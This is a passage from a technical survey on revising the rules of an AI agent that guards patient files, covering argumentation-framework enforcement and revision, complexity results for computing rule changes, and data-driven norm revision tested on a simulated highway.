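The case for these models rests mainly on short worked examples that their designers chose or invented. Such examples can refute a model, as when the suspension that survived without a breach ruled out contraction by a conclusion as a model of annulment. But handling an example correctly shows only that a model can express the distinction in question. Testing whether lawyers would accept its answers in cases its designers did not select would require a comparison with a sample of decided cases. Nor can a model settle how far a change *should* reach, because whether the sanction stands depends on the type of repeal, the effective date and the treatment of earlier conclusions, all of which someone has to choose.

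To compute any of these results, a company needs more than its current rule base. Its log should contain:

- every wording that a rule has had, with the date of its adoption and the dates on which it was in force
- for every change, the date of adoption, the date from which it takes effect, whether it cancels past effects, and the rule that authorised it
- for every priority, the rules that it ranks and the dates on which it held
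- for every decision, the facts and their dates, the version of the rules, the rules that applied and those that prevailed
- for every later decision that relied on an earlier one, a link between the two.

An auditor cannot reconstruct the version of 1 March without the old wordings. If the links are missing, annulling a rule requires a search for everything that might have depended on it. The dependence set for this search is computed from the text of the rules, so it contains every conclusion that could rest on the annulled rule. A log of actual decisions would narrow the search to those that did. The log would also have to include decisions made by people. If a manager suspended the agent by hand on 3 March and noted no reason, no program could trace the suspension to rule 2.

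## Formal studies of amendment as a change in arguments

An operator can also describe the patient-file dispute by the arguments on each side. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung reduced such disputes to a directed graph, the *abstract argumentation framework*. Its nodes are arguments, its arrows are *attacks*, and it records nothing else about the arguments. Three of them are enough for the ward's request:

- S: The agent should send the file, because the ward needs it.
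- B: The agent must not send the file, because it is a client record (rule 1) and client records stay inside the company (rule 2).
- E: The agent may send the file, because rule 5 permits it in an emergency and prevails over rule 2.

B attacks S, and E attacks B. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if it contains no attacks, and it *defends* an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. On 1 March only S and B existed, so {B} was admissible and S had no defence. Once the operator adds E, {E, S} is admissible and B has no defence.

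Larger frameworks often have several admissible sets, and a *semantics* selects some of them as *extensions*. A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that is not contained in a larger one. A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The *grounded* extension, the most cautious, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and keeps adding whatever they defend. If two arguments attack only each other, each forms a preferred extension, while the grounded extension is empty.

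### Making an argument win

*Enforcement* changes a framework so that a chosen set of arguments becomes acceptable. *Strict* enforcement requires the set itself to be an extension, while *non-strict* enforcement only requires it to be part of one. Adding E enforces {S} non-strictly, because the extension also contains E.

*Expanding Argumentation Frameworks* (2010), by Ringo Baumann and Gerhard Brewka, established when enforcement is possible, and Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation*, extend the results to more semantics. The answer depends on which edits are allowed:

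- An *expansion* adds arguments or attacks and deletes nothing. It can never enforce a set whose members attack each other.
- A *normal* expansion adds no attacks between old arguments. It cannot strictly enforce a set that fails to defend itself. On 1 March, for example, {S} could become an extension by itself only if S attacked B.
- A *strong* expansion is a normal one in which old arguments do not attack new ones. It can non-strictly enforce any conflict-free set, by adding one argument that attacks everything outside the set.
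- A *weak* expansion is a normal one in which new arguments do not attack old ones. Under stable or preferred semantics, it cannot rescue a set that is not already part of an extension.
- A *local update* keeps the arguments and changes only the attacks. It can enforce any non-empty set, strictly or non-strictly.

The construction for strong expansions is too blunt for an amendment, since it amounts to a rule that overrides every other consideration in the dispute. In *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?*, Baumann (2012) therefore looks for the smallest change, counting each added or removed attack as one edit. Adding an argument does not count as an edit, because an argument without attacks settles no conflict. In one of Baumann's examples, a speaker needs one edit if any edit is allowed and two if existing attacks must stay, but cannot succeed with weak expansions. Baumann also proves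 that, under stable or preferred semantics, strong expansions need no more edits than expansions of any other kind. An operator who can only add new arguments against old ones therefore needs no more edits than one who can also add attacks between existing arguments.

Enforcing one set of arguments does not protect past decisions. *Status enforcement* comes closer, because it specifies both which arguments to accept and which to reject. The operator could require that S be accepted while the argument for sending a file to an insurer is still rejected. *Control argumentation frameworks* deal with objections that may or may not arise. They divide a framework into fixed, uncertain and controllable parts, and the task is to choose controllable arguments that make the target acceptable however the uncertain parts turn out. One can also keep the graph and change the semantics, which Baumann and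 colleagues compare to judging a case by the standards of civil instead of criminal law.

### Finding the nearest outcome

Enforcement can also change the status of arguments it doesn't target. *On the Revision of Argumentation Systems* (Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues, 2014) presents a revision method meant to limit this. The method takes a formula about arguments, such as "accept S and reject the insurer's argument", and finds the sets of arguments that satisfy it and are closest to the current extensions, measured, for example, by how many arguments enter or leave. It then builds frameworks that have those sets as their extensions, without adding arguments.

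Counting attacks would give a different result. In one example, the accepted arguments are b, d and e, and the goal is to reject e. Changing a single attack can achieve this in two ways, but one of them also makes argument c acceptable.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues adapt six postulates from the AGM tradition and prove a representation theorem. An operator satisfies the postulates exactly when there is a ranking of all sets of arguments, with the current extensions first, from which the operator picks the best-ranked sets that satisfy the formula. As with the AGM theorems, the postulates do not determine which ranking to use, so it must be supplied separately.

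The method can return several frameworks. Suppose that a, b and c do not attack each other, and that exactly one of a and b should now be acceptable. The nearest outcomes are {a, c} and {b, c}. One version of the method returns two frameworks, one in which a attacks b and one in which b attacks a. Another version returns a single framework in which a and b attack each other, which requires a second edit. In legislative terms, the first version produces two drafts that set opposite priorities, and the second produces one draft that leaves the priority open.

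An agent that has to keep acting needs a single framework, if only because the next revision must start from one. Diller, Haret and colleagues (2018), in *An Extension-Based Approach to Belief Revision in Abstract Argumentation*, show why one can be difficult to obtain. Suppose there are accepted arguments for letting a ward read, copy and forward a file, and the board decides that no ward may do all three. The nearest outcomes each drop one of the three arguments, but no framework has exactly these outcomes as its stable extensions. Any two of the arguments appear together in some outcome, so no two of them may attack each other, and nothing in that outcome then excludes the third.

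Diller and colleagues solve this by allowing only *compliant* rankings, whose best-ranked sets always fit some framework. With that restriction, they prove a representation theorem for stable, preferred and two related semantics. In the example, the board must then either favour some of the three outcomes arbitrarily or accept a larger loss, such as leaving the ward only one of the three permissions. A written rule avoids this difficulty because its condition can combine two facts, as in "a ward that has read and copied a file may not forward it".

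Diller and colleagues prove that no operator satisfies all the postulates for *complete* semantics, which selects every admissible set that contains all the arguments it defends. In *AGM Meets Abstract Argumentation*, Baumann and Brewka (2015) also found that standard distance-based methods fail for frameworks when two frameworks count as equivalent only if they still agree after any expansion. They give an operator that satisfies all the postulates for one semantics.

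### The unverified caller, computed by hand

Suppose that rule 5 is in force and the rule base also contains rule 3, the reminder that patient files stay inside the company. Rule 5 prevails over rule 3 as well. A further rule makes rule 5 inapplicable to callers whose credentials the agent cannot verify. A real ward calls from a new number, and the agent cannot verify it. This adds two arguments:

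- R: The agent must not send the file, because rule 3 forbids it.
- V: Rule 5 does not apply, because the agent cannot verify the caller.

B and R attack S, E attacks B and R, and V attacks E. Nothing attacks V, so the only preferred extension is {V, B, R}. The agent therefore refuses. The operator wants S to be in a preferred extension.

Baumann's formula gives the minimum number of changes, which is the smallest total over all sets T that contain S. The total for T is the number of attacks inside T plus the number of outside arguments that attack T and that T does not attack. For {S} the total is 0 + 2, because B and R attack S and S attacks neither. For {S, E} it is 0 + 1, because only V attacks the set without being attacked back. For {S, E, V} it is 1 + 0, because V attacks E inside the set. The other thirteen sets all have totals of two or more, so the minimum is one.

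Four different edits achieve that minimum, and the table compares them with some that cost two:

| Edit | Cost | Change in the rules that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Add an argument that attacks V | 1 | Enact that a call through the hospital's switchboard counts as verification |
| Delete the attack of V on E | 1 | Repeal the verification rule |
| Let E attack V | 1 | None |
| Let S attack V | 1 | None |
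| Add an argument that attacks B and R | 2 | Enact a second permission, for example on a manager's approval, that prevails over rules 2 and 3 |
| Let S attack B and R | 2 | Give the ward's need the same rank as rules 2 and 3 |
| Delete the attacks of B and R on S | 2 | None |

The first two edits are changes of the same size, but the first helps callers whom the hospital can vouch for, while the second releases files to anyone who claims to be an emergency ward. The fourth is absurd as a rule, because it would treat the ward's need for the file as proof that the caller is a ward. The third, fourth and sixth edits produce a second preferred extension in which the bans are still accepted, so they would fail under grounded semantics.

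### Edits that match no rule

The last column of the table requires knowing how the arguments were built. *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics* (Prakken, 2023) uses ASPIC+, a system that builds arguments by chaining rules from premises. One argument can attack another in three ways. It *rebuts* the other if it contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule, *undercuts* it if it concludes that such a rule does not apply, and *undermines* it if it contradicts a disputable premise. Priorities can make a rebutting or undermining attack fail, but an undercutting attack always succeeds because it expresses an exception.

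Adding an argument therefore represents some exceptions well. Rule 4, the defeater, yields an argument that undercuts B, and rules 5 and 6 yield one that rebuts B and prevails. But narrowing attacks no argument; rule 2* replaces B with an argument that also needs the premise that this is not an emergency.

Deleting an attack corresponds less closely to changing a priority. Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out that changing preferences can affect which attacks succeed. But B and S have opposite conclusions, so each rebuts the other, and only B's attack succeeds because rule 2 ranks higher. If the operator reverses the ranking, B's attack fails and S's succeeds, so the reversal makes two edits at once. If the operator ranks the rules equally, both attacks succeed. No ranking makes both fail, which is why the last edit in the table matches no rule. V undercuts E, so no change of priority can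 remove that attack.

The third and fourth edits fail for another reason. The conclusion that the agent should or may send the file does not contradict the agent's failure to verify the caller, or the rule used to draw a consequence from that failure. So E and S cannot attack V unless somebody changes what the arguments contain.

Prakken also finds that Baumann and Brewka's result on conflict-free sets tacitly assumes that every argument outside the set can be attacked. Their construction adds an argument that attacks all of them, but some arguments cannot be attacked. If rules 1 and 2 were strict and nobody disputed that the file was a patient's, B would be one of these, and the theorem would not help the operator.

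One edit can also require others. Suppose rule 1 is defeasible and the operator adds an argument that an unconscious patient's file is not a client record. This attacks the step that classifies the file, and therefore also B and the argument that the agent must encrypt the file, since both contain that step. The abstract framework then needs at least three attacks instead of one. Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring that an attack on part of an argument also count as an attack on the whole, and Wallner develops constraints of this kind for edits to abstract frameworks. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) instead adds a relation between arguments and their parts to the graph, to show where a conflict arises and which other arguments depend on it.

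These dependencies make the number of attacks a poor measure of legal change. A new rule may produce many attacks because many arguments use the step it contradicts, but a single attack may reverse thousands of decisions. Snaith and Reed, who adapt AGM contraction and revision to structured arguments, instead measure minimal change by its effects on the whole system.

### Changing the rules behind the arguments

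Prakken's remedy is to fix in advance which premises and rules could enter the dispute. An expansion of the graph is allowed only if someone could produce it by adding premises, rules or preferences from this set while keeping the existing ones. For the company, the set could consist of the rules that the operator has authority to enact. The first and fifth edits in the table would be allowed if the set contained the rules they need, and the third and fourth would not. The second would not be allowed because it is a repeal, and expansions can only add elements.

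Borg and Bex (2021), in *Enforcing Sets of Formulas in Structured Argumentation*, enforce conclusions instead of arguments. Because adding a single argument is usually impossible, they add formulas to a knowledge base and let the system generate all the arguments that follow. They prove that this can always succeed if the desired conclusions follow from a consistent set of formulas and one of three conditions also holds: the set is maximally consistent; acceptance is monotonic, meaning that new information never overturns what was accepted; or the new information has nothing in common with the old, and unrelated information does not affect acceptance.

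The last two conditions rarely suit an exception, which must overturn an old conclusion about the same files. The theorem also covers whether enforcement is possible, but Borg and Bex leave how to achieve it to future work.

Their practical example is an argumentation system that the Dutch police use to handle complaints about online trade fraud. Its rules come from Dutch fraud law, and it gathers facts by questioning the complainant or consulting a database. It stops when no further information could change the conclusion. Enforcement here means finding the facts that would establish fraud, while the rules stay fixed. The company's agent could use the same method to find out which answer from an unverified caller would justify sending the file, but not to write a new exception.

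Rapberger and Ulbricht (2024), in *Repairing Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, go further by modifying the components from which the system builds its arguments. They do this to repair knowledge bases in which no assumption is acceptable. Modifying these components is closer to editing a rule base than changing the attacks between arguments is, but a rule base that needs an exception usually has a different fault, in that it reaches a clear but wrong conclusion.

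## Complexity results and solver tests on how fast a change can be computed

An agent applies its rule base to every request, while an operator changes it only occasionally. Computing a change can take far more time than applying the rules. Complexity results classify problems by how the worst-case computing time grows with the size of the input.

A problem is in *P* if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size (here mainly the number of rules). Doubling the rule base doubles the number of steps for a linear algorithm and quadruples it for a quadratic one. If the number of steps grows exponentially, one extra rule can double it.

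*NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest of these, and unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves all their instances in polynomial time. A standard example is *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a set of clauses such as "x or y or not z" can each be set to true or false so that every clause is true. With 30 variables there are over a billion combinations, but checking any one takes a single pass through the clauses. Researchers prove that another problem is just as hard by translating 3-SAT into it.

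Even checking a proposed solution is hard at the next level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, Σ₂ᴾ, because it requires ruling out every counterexample. *EXPTIME* is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Its complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

### Applying a rule base

Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, proves that a program can draw all the conclusions of a defeasible theory without variables in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. The algorithm first translates defeaters and priorities into ordinary rules, which makes the theory longer by at most a constant factor. It then crosses things out:

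1. When it has proved a statement, it deletes the statement from the condition of every rule.
2. When it has found a statement unprovable, it deletes every rule that has the statement in its condition.
3. A rule whose condition is now empty supports its result. A statement with no rules left has no support.
4. A statement with support is proved if its opposite has none.

Suppose an insurer asks for a patient file. No fact or rule supports *emergency*, so the algorithm deletes rule 5, the permission for emergencies, which leaves nothing to support sending the file. Because this is a patient file, the algorithm removes that condition from rule 1, which then has no conditions left and yields *record*. Removing *record* from the condition of rule 2 leaves that rule with no conditions either, so the ban follows.

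The algorithm runs in linear time because it deletes each condition and each rule at most once, and its data structure gives direct access to the next deletion. It also helps that only rules for and against the ban can affect it directly, and that this group never changes during the computation. In default logic, an older logic for rules with exceptions, cautious inference is at least as hard as showing that a 3-SAT problem has no solution, even for very simple rules. Maher reports that an implementation called Delores ran large but simple theories very quickly, although translating defeaters and priorities added a large constant factor.

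Rules with variables take more computation. A rule about any agent, any file and any recipient stands for one rule per combination, so with 100 names it can have a million instances. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) shows that inference with variables is EXPTIME-complete in a variant of the logic designed for large data sets. The exponential growth comes from the number of variables in a rule. If no rule has more than three, the number of instances grows only with the cube of the number of names.

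### Changing priorities or facts

Governatori and colleagues keep the facts and rules fixed and ask whether a different set of priorities would change the status of a conclusion p. This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a program can check a proposed set of priorities by recomputing the conclusions in linear time.

The hardness proof translates 3-SAT into rules. Every literal in a clause, such as "x" or "not z", gets a rule that supports it unconditionally, and each literal supports the statement that its clause is satisfied. For each clause, another unconditional rule supports the opposite, that the clause is unsatisfied, and any unsatisfied clause supports p. Since the rules for "x" and "not x" conflict, ranking them amounts to choosing whether x is true. Some ranking therefore makes p unprovable exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. An operator who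 lifts a ban also makes a conclusion unprovable, so the proof covers a task that matters for exceptions.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues report that changing the strengths of norms in a constraint hierarchy is also NP-complete, even when a table already lists how every option fares on every constraint. Their procedure for changing the text of the norms needs no such search, because it goes through the soft constraints only once.

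Pasetto proves that the problem of changing facts belongs to the same complexity class. Given a theory, a conclusion and a list of facts that one may add or remove, the problem is to decide whether some selection from the list changes the conclusion's status. It is therefore hard in general for a forger to find false claims that would release a file, but this gives the company little protection because one false claim may be enough.

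### Finding a norm from labelled behaviour

Sometimes the operator knows which outcomes were bad but not which rule would have prevented them. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a steep street where heavy vehicles sometimes crash into a barrier. Drivers can't simply obey a ban on crashing, so the rule needs to ban something they can control, such as driving a heavy vehicle there at more than 15 mph. The synthesis problem starts with a set of *traces*, which are sequences of states, each labelled good or bad. A prohibition consists of a condition, a prohibited state and a deadline, and a trace violates it if the prohibited state occurs once the condition has held and before the deadline. The problem is to decide whether there is a prohibition that every bad trace violates and no good trace does.

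This problem is NP-complete, and so are the versions for obligations and for sets of norms. The proof for prohibitions again starts from 3-SAT:

1. Take two states, s and t. Label the trace (s, t) bad, and label s alone and t alone good. The condition must then hold at s, and t must be prohibited.
2. For each variable x, add two states, u and v. Making u a deadline will mean that x is true, and making v a deadline will mean that x is false.
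3. Label (s, v, u, t) good, so that at least one of u and v has to be a deadline. Label (s, v, t, s, u, t) bad, so that they cannot both be.
4. For each clause, add a good trace that runs from s to t through the three states for its literals. At least one of these must be a deadline, so at least one literal is true.

A few more short traces rule out u and v as the condition or the prohibited state. A suitable norm then exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

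Minimal revision adds an existing norm and a number m to the input. The task is to decide whether a norm within m edits of the old one classifies every trace correctly. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove this NP-complete by setting m so high that every norm is within m edits, which makes the problem the same as synthesis. The task is easier for an operator who expects a small edit. One way to count edits is to count the state descriptions added to or removed from the norm's three parts. If the traces contain 1,000 different states, there are 3,000 single edits and about 4.5 million pairs of edits, and a program can test each against the traces quickly.

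Sometimes no edit to a norm works. For example, no conditional norm can distinguish a good trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) from a bad trace (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃), because such norms cannot depend on how often a state occurs. To distinguish them, the operator would have to record more about each state.

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, start from a complete model instead of a sample of behaviour. Their input lists every state of the system, the actions available to each agent and the transitions those actions cause. It also includes an objective in a temporal logic, such as "every request is eventually met". They ask whether forbidding some actions would guarantee the objective.

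With static norms, which always forbid the same actions in the same state, the problem is NP-complete. But static norms can be too weak. Suppose a producer can serve only one of two customers at a time, and both keep asking. A static norm can either exclude one customer forever or leave the choice open and risk the same result. A *dynamic* norm has its own state, so it can make the producer alternate.

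For dynamic norms, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. A norm that depends on what has happened before may need exponentially many states, so even writing it down may take more than polynomial time. The hardness proof simulates an alternating Turing machine, with the agent choosing some moves and the environment choosing the others. The norm has to select the agent's moves so that the machine accepts no matter what the environment does.

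A norm found from traces fits the recorded behaviour but may fail on the next request, while a norm found from a full model meets the objective on every path in that model. A full model with 30 independent yes-or-no properties has over a billion states.

### Enforcing arguments

*Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation* (Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2017) studies argumentation frameworks in which only the attacks between arguments can change. The problem is to decide whether at most k changes can make a given set of arguments an extension (strict enforcement) or part of one (non-strict enforcement).

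| Semantics | Strict | Non-strict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free, naive | P | P |
| Admissible | P | NP-complete |
| Stable | P | NP-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Grounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preferred | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Semi-stable | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Stage | In Σ₂ᴾ, and at least as hard as showing that a 3-SAT problem has no solution | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

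A naive extension is a conflict-free set that no larger conflict-free set contains. An admissible set covers its own members and the arguments they attack, and it is a semi-stable extension if no other admissible set covers all of these and more. Stage extensions are defined the same way, with conflict-free sets in place of admissible ones.

Strict enforcement under admissible semantics is easy because it only requires computing the total in Baumann's formula for the target set. Non-strict enforcement also requires choosing which other arguments to accept. In the example of the unverified caller, four other arguments gave sixteen sets to compare, and thirty would give over a billion. Under preferred semantics, strict enforcement also requires showing that no larger admissible set contains the target.

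In abstract argumentation, too, changing a framework can be harder than applying it. Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo point out in *Extension Enforcement under Grounded Semantics in Abstract Argumentation* that enforcement is NP-hard under grounded semantics, although deciding whether an argument is accepted is not.

Protecting old decisions can make the problem even harder. If the operator wants some extension to accept sending the file to the ward, the problem is NP-complete under admissible or stable semantics. Niskanen and Järvisalo report in *Strong Refinements for Hard Problems in Argumentation Dynamics* that the general problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-complete if no extension may accept sending a file to an insurer. A program must then check every extension of the edited framework for the unwanted argument.

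### What solvers do with the hard cases

Programs can often solve NP-complete problems of useful size because real inputs seldom resemble the worst case. *Pakota* (Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo, 2016) describes a system that uses a *MaxSAT* solver for enforcement problems. The solver must satisfy every hard clause and satisfies as many soft clauses as possible. The hard clauses require the target set to be acceptable, and each possible attack has a soft clause that is satisfied if the attack is left as it was. The best solution therefore changes as few attacks as possible.

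For the Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems, Pakota alternates between two solvers. The first proposes an edit by solving an easier version of the problem. The second looks for a counterexample, such as a larger admissible set. If it finds one, the system excludes the failed edit and tries again. In a five-argument example from Niskanen and Järvisalo, the target is {d}. Removing one attack makes {d} admissible but also makes the larger set {a, c, d} admissible, and the smallest edit that works makes three changes.

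Five arguments allow 25 possible attacks and so about 33.5 million frameworks, too many to exclude failures efficiently one at a time. Niskanen and Järvisalo use theorems about which changes leave an extension intact to exclude many frameworks after a single counterexample. In their tests, this significantly reduced run times and let the solver handle larger frameworks. The problem's complexity class stayed the same, so the class alone is a poor guide to how long an operator will wait. However, the tests used abstract frameworks, not rule bases.

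Better analysis can also remove the need for a solver. An earlier system handled strict enforcement under stable semantics with integer programming, a general method for hard optimisation problems. Wallner and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for the same problem.

### Checking a change to an access policy

Access-control policies specify who may read or send which data. *Change-impact analysis* compares two versions of such a policy to look for requests that get different decisions. A program can easily check one request by applying both versions, but determining whether *any* request gets a different decision is NP-complete, even for policies with very simple rules.

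The proof reduces 3-SAT to comparing two policies. The old policy refuses every request. The new policy has one rule for each clause, which refuses requests that make all three of the clause's literals false, and it allows all other requests. A request then gets a different decision under the new policy exactly when it satisfies every clause.

A solver that finds a difference returns a concrete request, which the operator can judge without knowing any logic. For example, if the operator adds rule 5 and nobody ranks it against the ban on sending evidence, the solver might return an emergency ward's request for a file that is also evidence in a lawsuit, because the agent would now send that file.

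A narrow exception reduces the search, because a new rule cannot affect a request that fails its condition. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,048,576 possible requests. If the exception applies only when three attributes have particular values, 131,072 remain to be searched. Rewording a definition may not narrow the search in this way.

### The search for a single exception

Suppose a rule base has n separate pairs of conflicting rules, and the operator wants to remove an unwanted conclusion by changing only the rules' priorities. If one rule in each pair must prevail, a naive search tries up to 2ⁿ rankings. If pairs may also be left unranked, the search tries up to 3ⁿ. The times below assume one millisecond per ranking.

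| Conflicting pairs | One rule must prevail | Pairs may stay unranked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 rankings, 1 second | 59,049 rankings, 1 minute |
| 20 | About 1 million, 17 minutes | About 3.5 billion, 40 days |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion, 12 days | About 206 trillion, 6,500 years |

If the operator adds one exception that conflicts with three existing rules and leaves all other priorities alone, there are 3³ = 27 rankings to try. This takes 27 milliseconds, however many other pairs the base contains. The restricted search can miss a solution that requires changes elsewhere, but it leaves the rankings among the old rules unchanged.

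Unless P equals NP, the hardness results rule out a tool that quickly finds a suitable ranking for every possible rule base. They do not determine how long the search takes on a particular base, and even the naive method can handle ten conflicting pairs. They also do not apply when the operator already knows the exception, because writing rule 4, the defeater for emergencies, requires no search. The agent can then draw its new conclusions in linear time. The hard problems arise when the operator wants a program to find the rule, prove that an edit is the smallest possible, or rule out side effects on every possible request.

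Rerunning past cases takes less computation than the last of these checks, but it covers only requests that have already occurred. At a millisecond per decision, testing all 27 rankings on 10,000 past decisions takes four and a half minutes. The exception in the patient-file case took nine days, so nearly all of that delay would have to come from people noticing the problem and deciding what the rule should be.

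## Simulations of agent systems that revise norms while running

Researchers have tried to automate the two slow tasks in the patient-file case, noticing a bad refusal and deciding what the rule should be. They test this software on simulated *normative multi-agent systems*, in which many independent programs share an environment and a set of norms. A monitor records what the agents do and detects violations, and an agent that breaks a norm usually pays a fine or faces another sanction. The alternative to sanctions is *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible, as when a city closes a road instead of fining people who drive on it.

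Most examples come from traffic. A designer can set a speed limit, but whether it prevents jams depends on how many vehicles are on the road, whether something blocks a lane and how drivers react to one another. In an *open* system, vehicles that other people built also enter and leave, so the designer cannot test every combination in advance. The objectives may change too.

### Duties that exist when the norm changes

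A conditional norm creates a separate duty each time its condition comes true. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, which sets out the main types of revision, each duty lasts until the agent fulfils it, breaks it or reaches its deadline. If the operator changes the norm before then, the system needs instructions for handling the duties that already exist.

Suppose the agent must obtain a receipt within 30 days of releasing a file, and on 20 March the operator shortens this to 10 days. For a file released on 5 March, the operator has four options:

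- Keep the old duty, which runs until 4 April. For some weeks, the agent then works under two different deadlines.
- Cancel it. The agent never has to obtain a receipt for that file.
- Convert it to the new deadline of 15 March. The agent is then in breach at once and could have done nothing to avoid it.
- Restart the period on the day of the change, which gives a deadline of 30 March.

Keeping the old duty is the safest choice when a norm becomes stricter, but it can defeat an exception. Suppose a ward asks for a file on 9 March, and the ban on sending it lasts until the request is closed. If existing bans survive the change of 10 March, the agent must still refuse this ward, although it would help one that called an hour after the change. An operator who adds an exception should therefore also lift the open bans that it covers. (This differs from a retroactive change, which alters duties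 that an agent has already fulfilled or broken.)

### Relaxing and strengthening

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* compares norm sets by the behaviours that violate them. If M is a model of everything the system can do, Viol(M, N) is the set of all paths through M that break at least one norm in N. Replacing N with N′ is a *relaxation* if Viol(M, N′) is a proper subset of Viol(M, N), a *strengthening* if it is a proper superset, and an *alteration* otherwise.

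Rule 2* relaxes rule 2 by exempting emergencies from the ban on sending client records. If the operator also requires the agent to send the file in an emergency, the revision is an alteration, because refusing the ward now breaks a norm and sending the file no longer does.

A norm can be so strict that obeying it defeats its purpose. In one example, a city wants every car to cover a 10-kilometre road within 35 minutes, but the speed limit is 15 km/h, so a law-abiding driver needs at least 40 minutes. Raising the limit to 20 km/h relaxes the norm and cuts the minimum to 30 minutes. The city could also keep the limit and reduce the fine from €10,000 to €5, so that more drivers exceed the limit.

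### Revising a prohibition from recorded behaviour

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, automate the choice of revision. Their method, *Data-Driven Norm Revision* (DDNR), revises prohibitions that have a condition, a prohibited state and a deadline, such as a rule that a car entering the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. Since finding a norm that fits every trace is NP-complete, DDNR settles for one that fits better than the old norm:

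1. The monitor records each agent's behaviour as a trace.
2. An evaluator outside the method labels each trace good or bad for the system's objective.
3. To weaken the norm, DDNR collects facts from the traces that violate it. It uses them to narrow the condition, narrow the prohibited state or make the ban end in more situations. To strengthen the norm, it collects facts from compliant traces and makes the opposite changes. An alteration can combine both kinds.
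4. DDNR selects the candidate with the highest *accuracy*, which is the number of good traces it permits plus the number of bad traces it forbids, divided by the number of all traces.

Applied to the patient-file case, the original norm could be that once someone requests a client record, the agent must not send it until the request is closed. Suppose the monitor has recorded four traces:

| Trace | First state | Second state | Third state | Label |
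|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ward requests record | Emergency | File sent | Good |
| 2 | Ward requests record | Routine | File sent | Bad |
| 3 | Insurer requests record | Routine | File sent | Bad |
| 4 | Insurer requests record | Routine | Request closed | Good |

Traces 1, 2 and 3 violate the norm, so DDNR draws its weakenings from them:

| Norm | Traces it forbids | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 4 |
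| Applies only to requests from insurers | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Applies only to requests from wards | 1, 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Also ends once there is an emergency | 2, 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Also ends once the request is routine | 1 | 1 of 4 |

DDNR selects the fourth norm in the table. Its rule language has no "not", so the condition cannot include "unless there is an emergency", but ending the ban early has the same effect here. The new norm is too permissive, because once there is an emergency, it no longer forbids sending the file to anyone, including an insurer. None of the four traces contains such a case.

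This revision depends on trace 1, in which an agent broke the ban and the result was good. The agent in the original story obeyed. If trace 1 had also ended with a closed request, and was labelled bad, DDNR would count it as bad behaviour that the norm had failed to forbid. No weakening of the norm could correct this error, but a strengthening that forbids both sending the file and reaching a state in which there is an emergency would classify all four traces correctly. The operator could block this absurd result by limiting which facts may appear in the prohibited state, as in the traffic experiments, but DDNR would still not find the exception. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe the same problem with a very low speed limit. If everyone obeys it and a jam forms, every trip is both compliant and bad, so the method can only propose stricter norms, even though the limit should be raised.

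### Results on a simulated highway

The experiments used a traffic simulator with cars and trucks on a 10-kilometre highway. Three quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it. A trip was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's CO₂ emissions stayed below 100 grams per second throughout. DDNR received only the labels, not these criteria. Each of 100 runs started with a randomly chosen speed norm and produced 1,500 traces. On average, as a share of all trips:

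| Norm | Good trips permitted | Bad trips forbidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 4% | 54% |
| Weakened | 52% | 4% | 56% |
| Strengthened | 47% | 28% | 75% |
| Altered | 48% | 30% | 78% |

Most of the random norms were too lax, so strengthening them offered much more room for improvement than weakening them. Adding an exception to a ban weakens it, and at least half of the norms did not improve when DDNR weakened them. The large gains in the table are therefore little evidence of how well DDNR handles exceptions.

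The table also shows regressions. A strengthened norm cannot permit anything the old one forbade, so the fall from 50% to 47% consists of good trips that became violations, about 45 in each run of 1,500. Choosing a candidate at random instead of by accuracy raised this loss to 25% of all trips, so comparing candidates on past cases prevented most of it.

Accuracy held up on a quarter of the traces, which DDNR had not used, where alteration raised it from 53% to 78%. On new traffic with no norm in force, it rose only from 50% to 59%. The paper's conclusion reports average gains of about 30% on the original data and 13% on unseen data, which do not match its tables. Neither test put the revised norm into force. Drivers change their behaviour when a limit changes, so a norm that classifies old trips well may still cause a jam.

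Revising several norms separately can also make them less accurate in combination. Dell'Anna and colleagues construct a case in which each of two norms becomes more accurate, but there is no longer any trace that both classify correctly. In their experiment with a speed norm and a distance norm, separate revision reduced the number of good trips that both norms permitted from 690 to 641 per run. Choosing the two revisions together raised it to 695, but both norms still permitted 355 bad trips, compared with 207 after separate revision.

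DDNR's computing time grows polynomially with the amount of data, provided the user caps the number of candidates. The experiments allowed at most 1,024 combinations of facts for each change to a part of a norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues give this polynomial bound but no measured run times, so the paper does not show whether DDNR could keep up with a busy system.

### Changing the sanction

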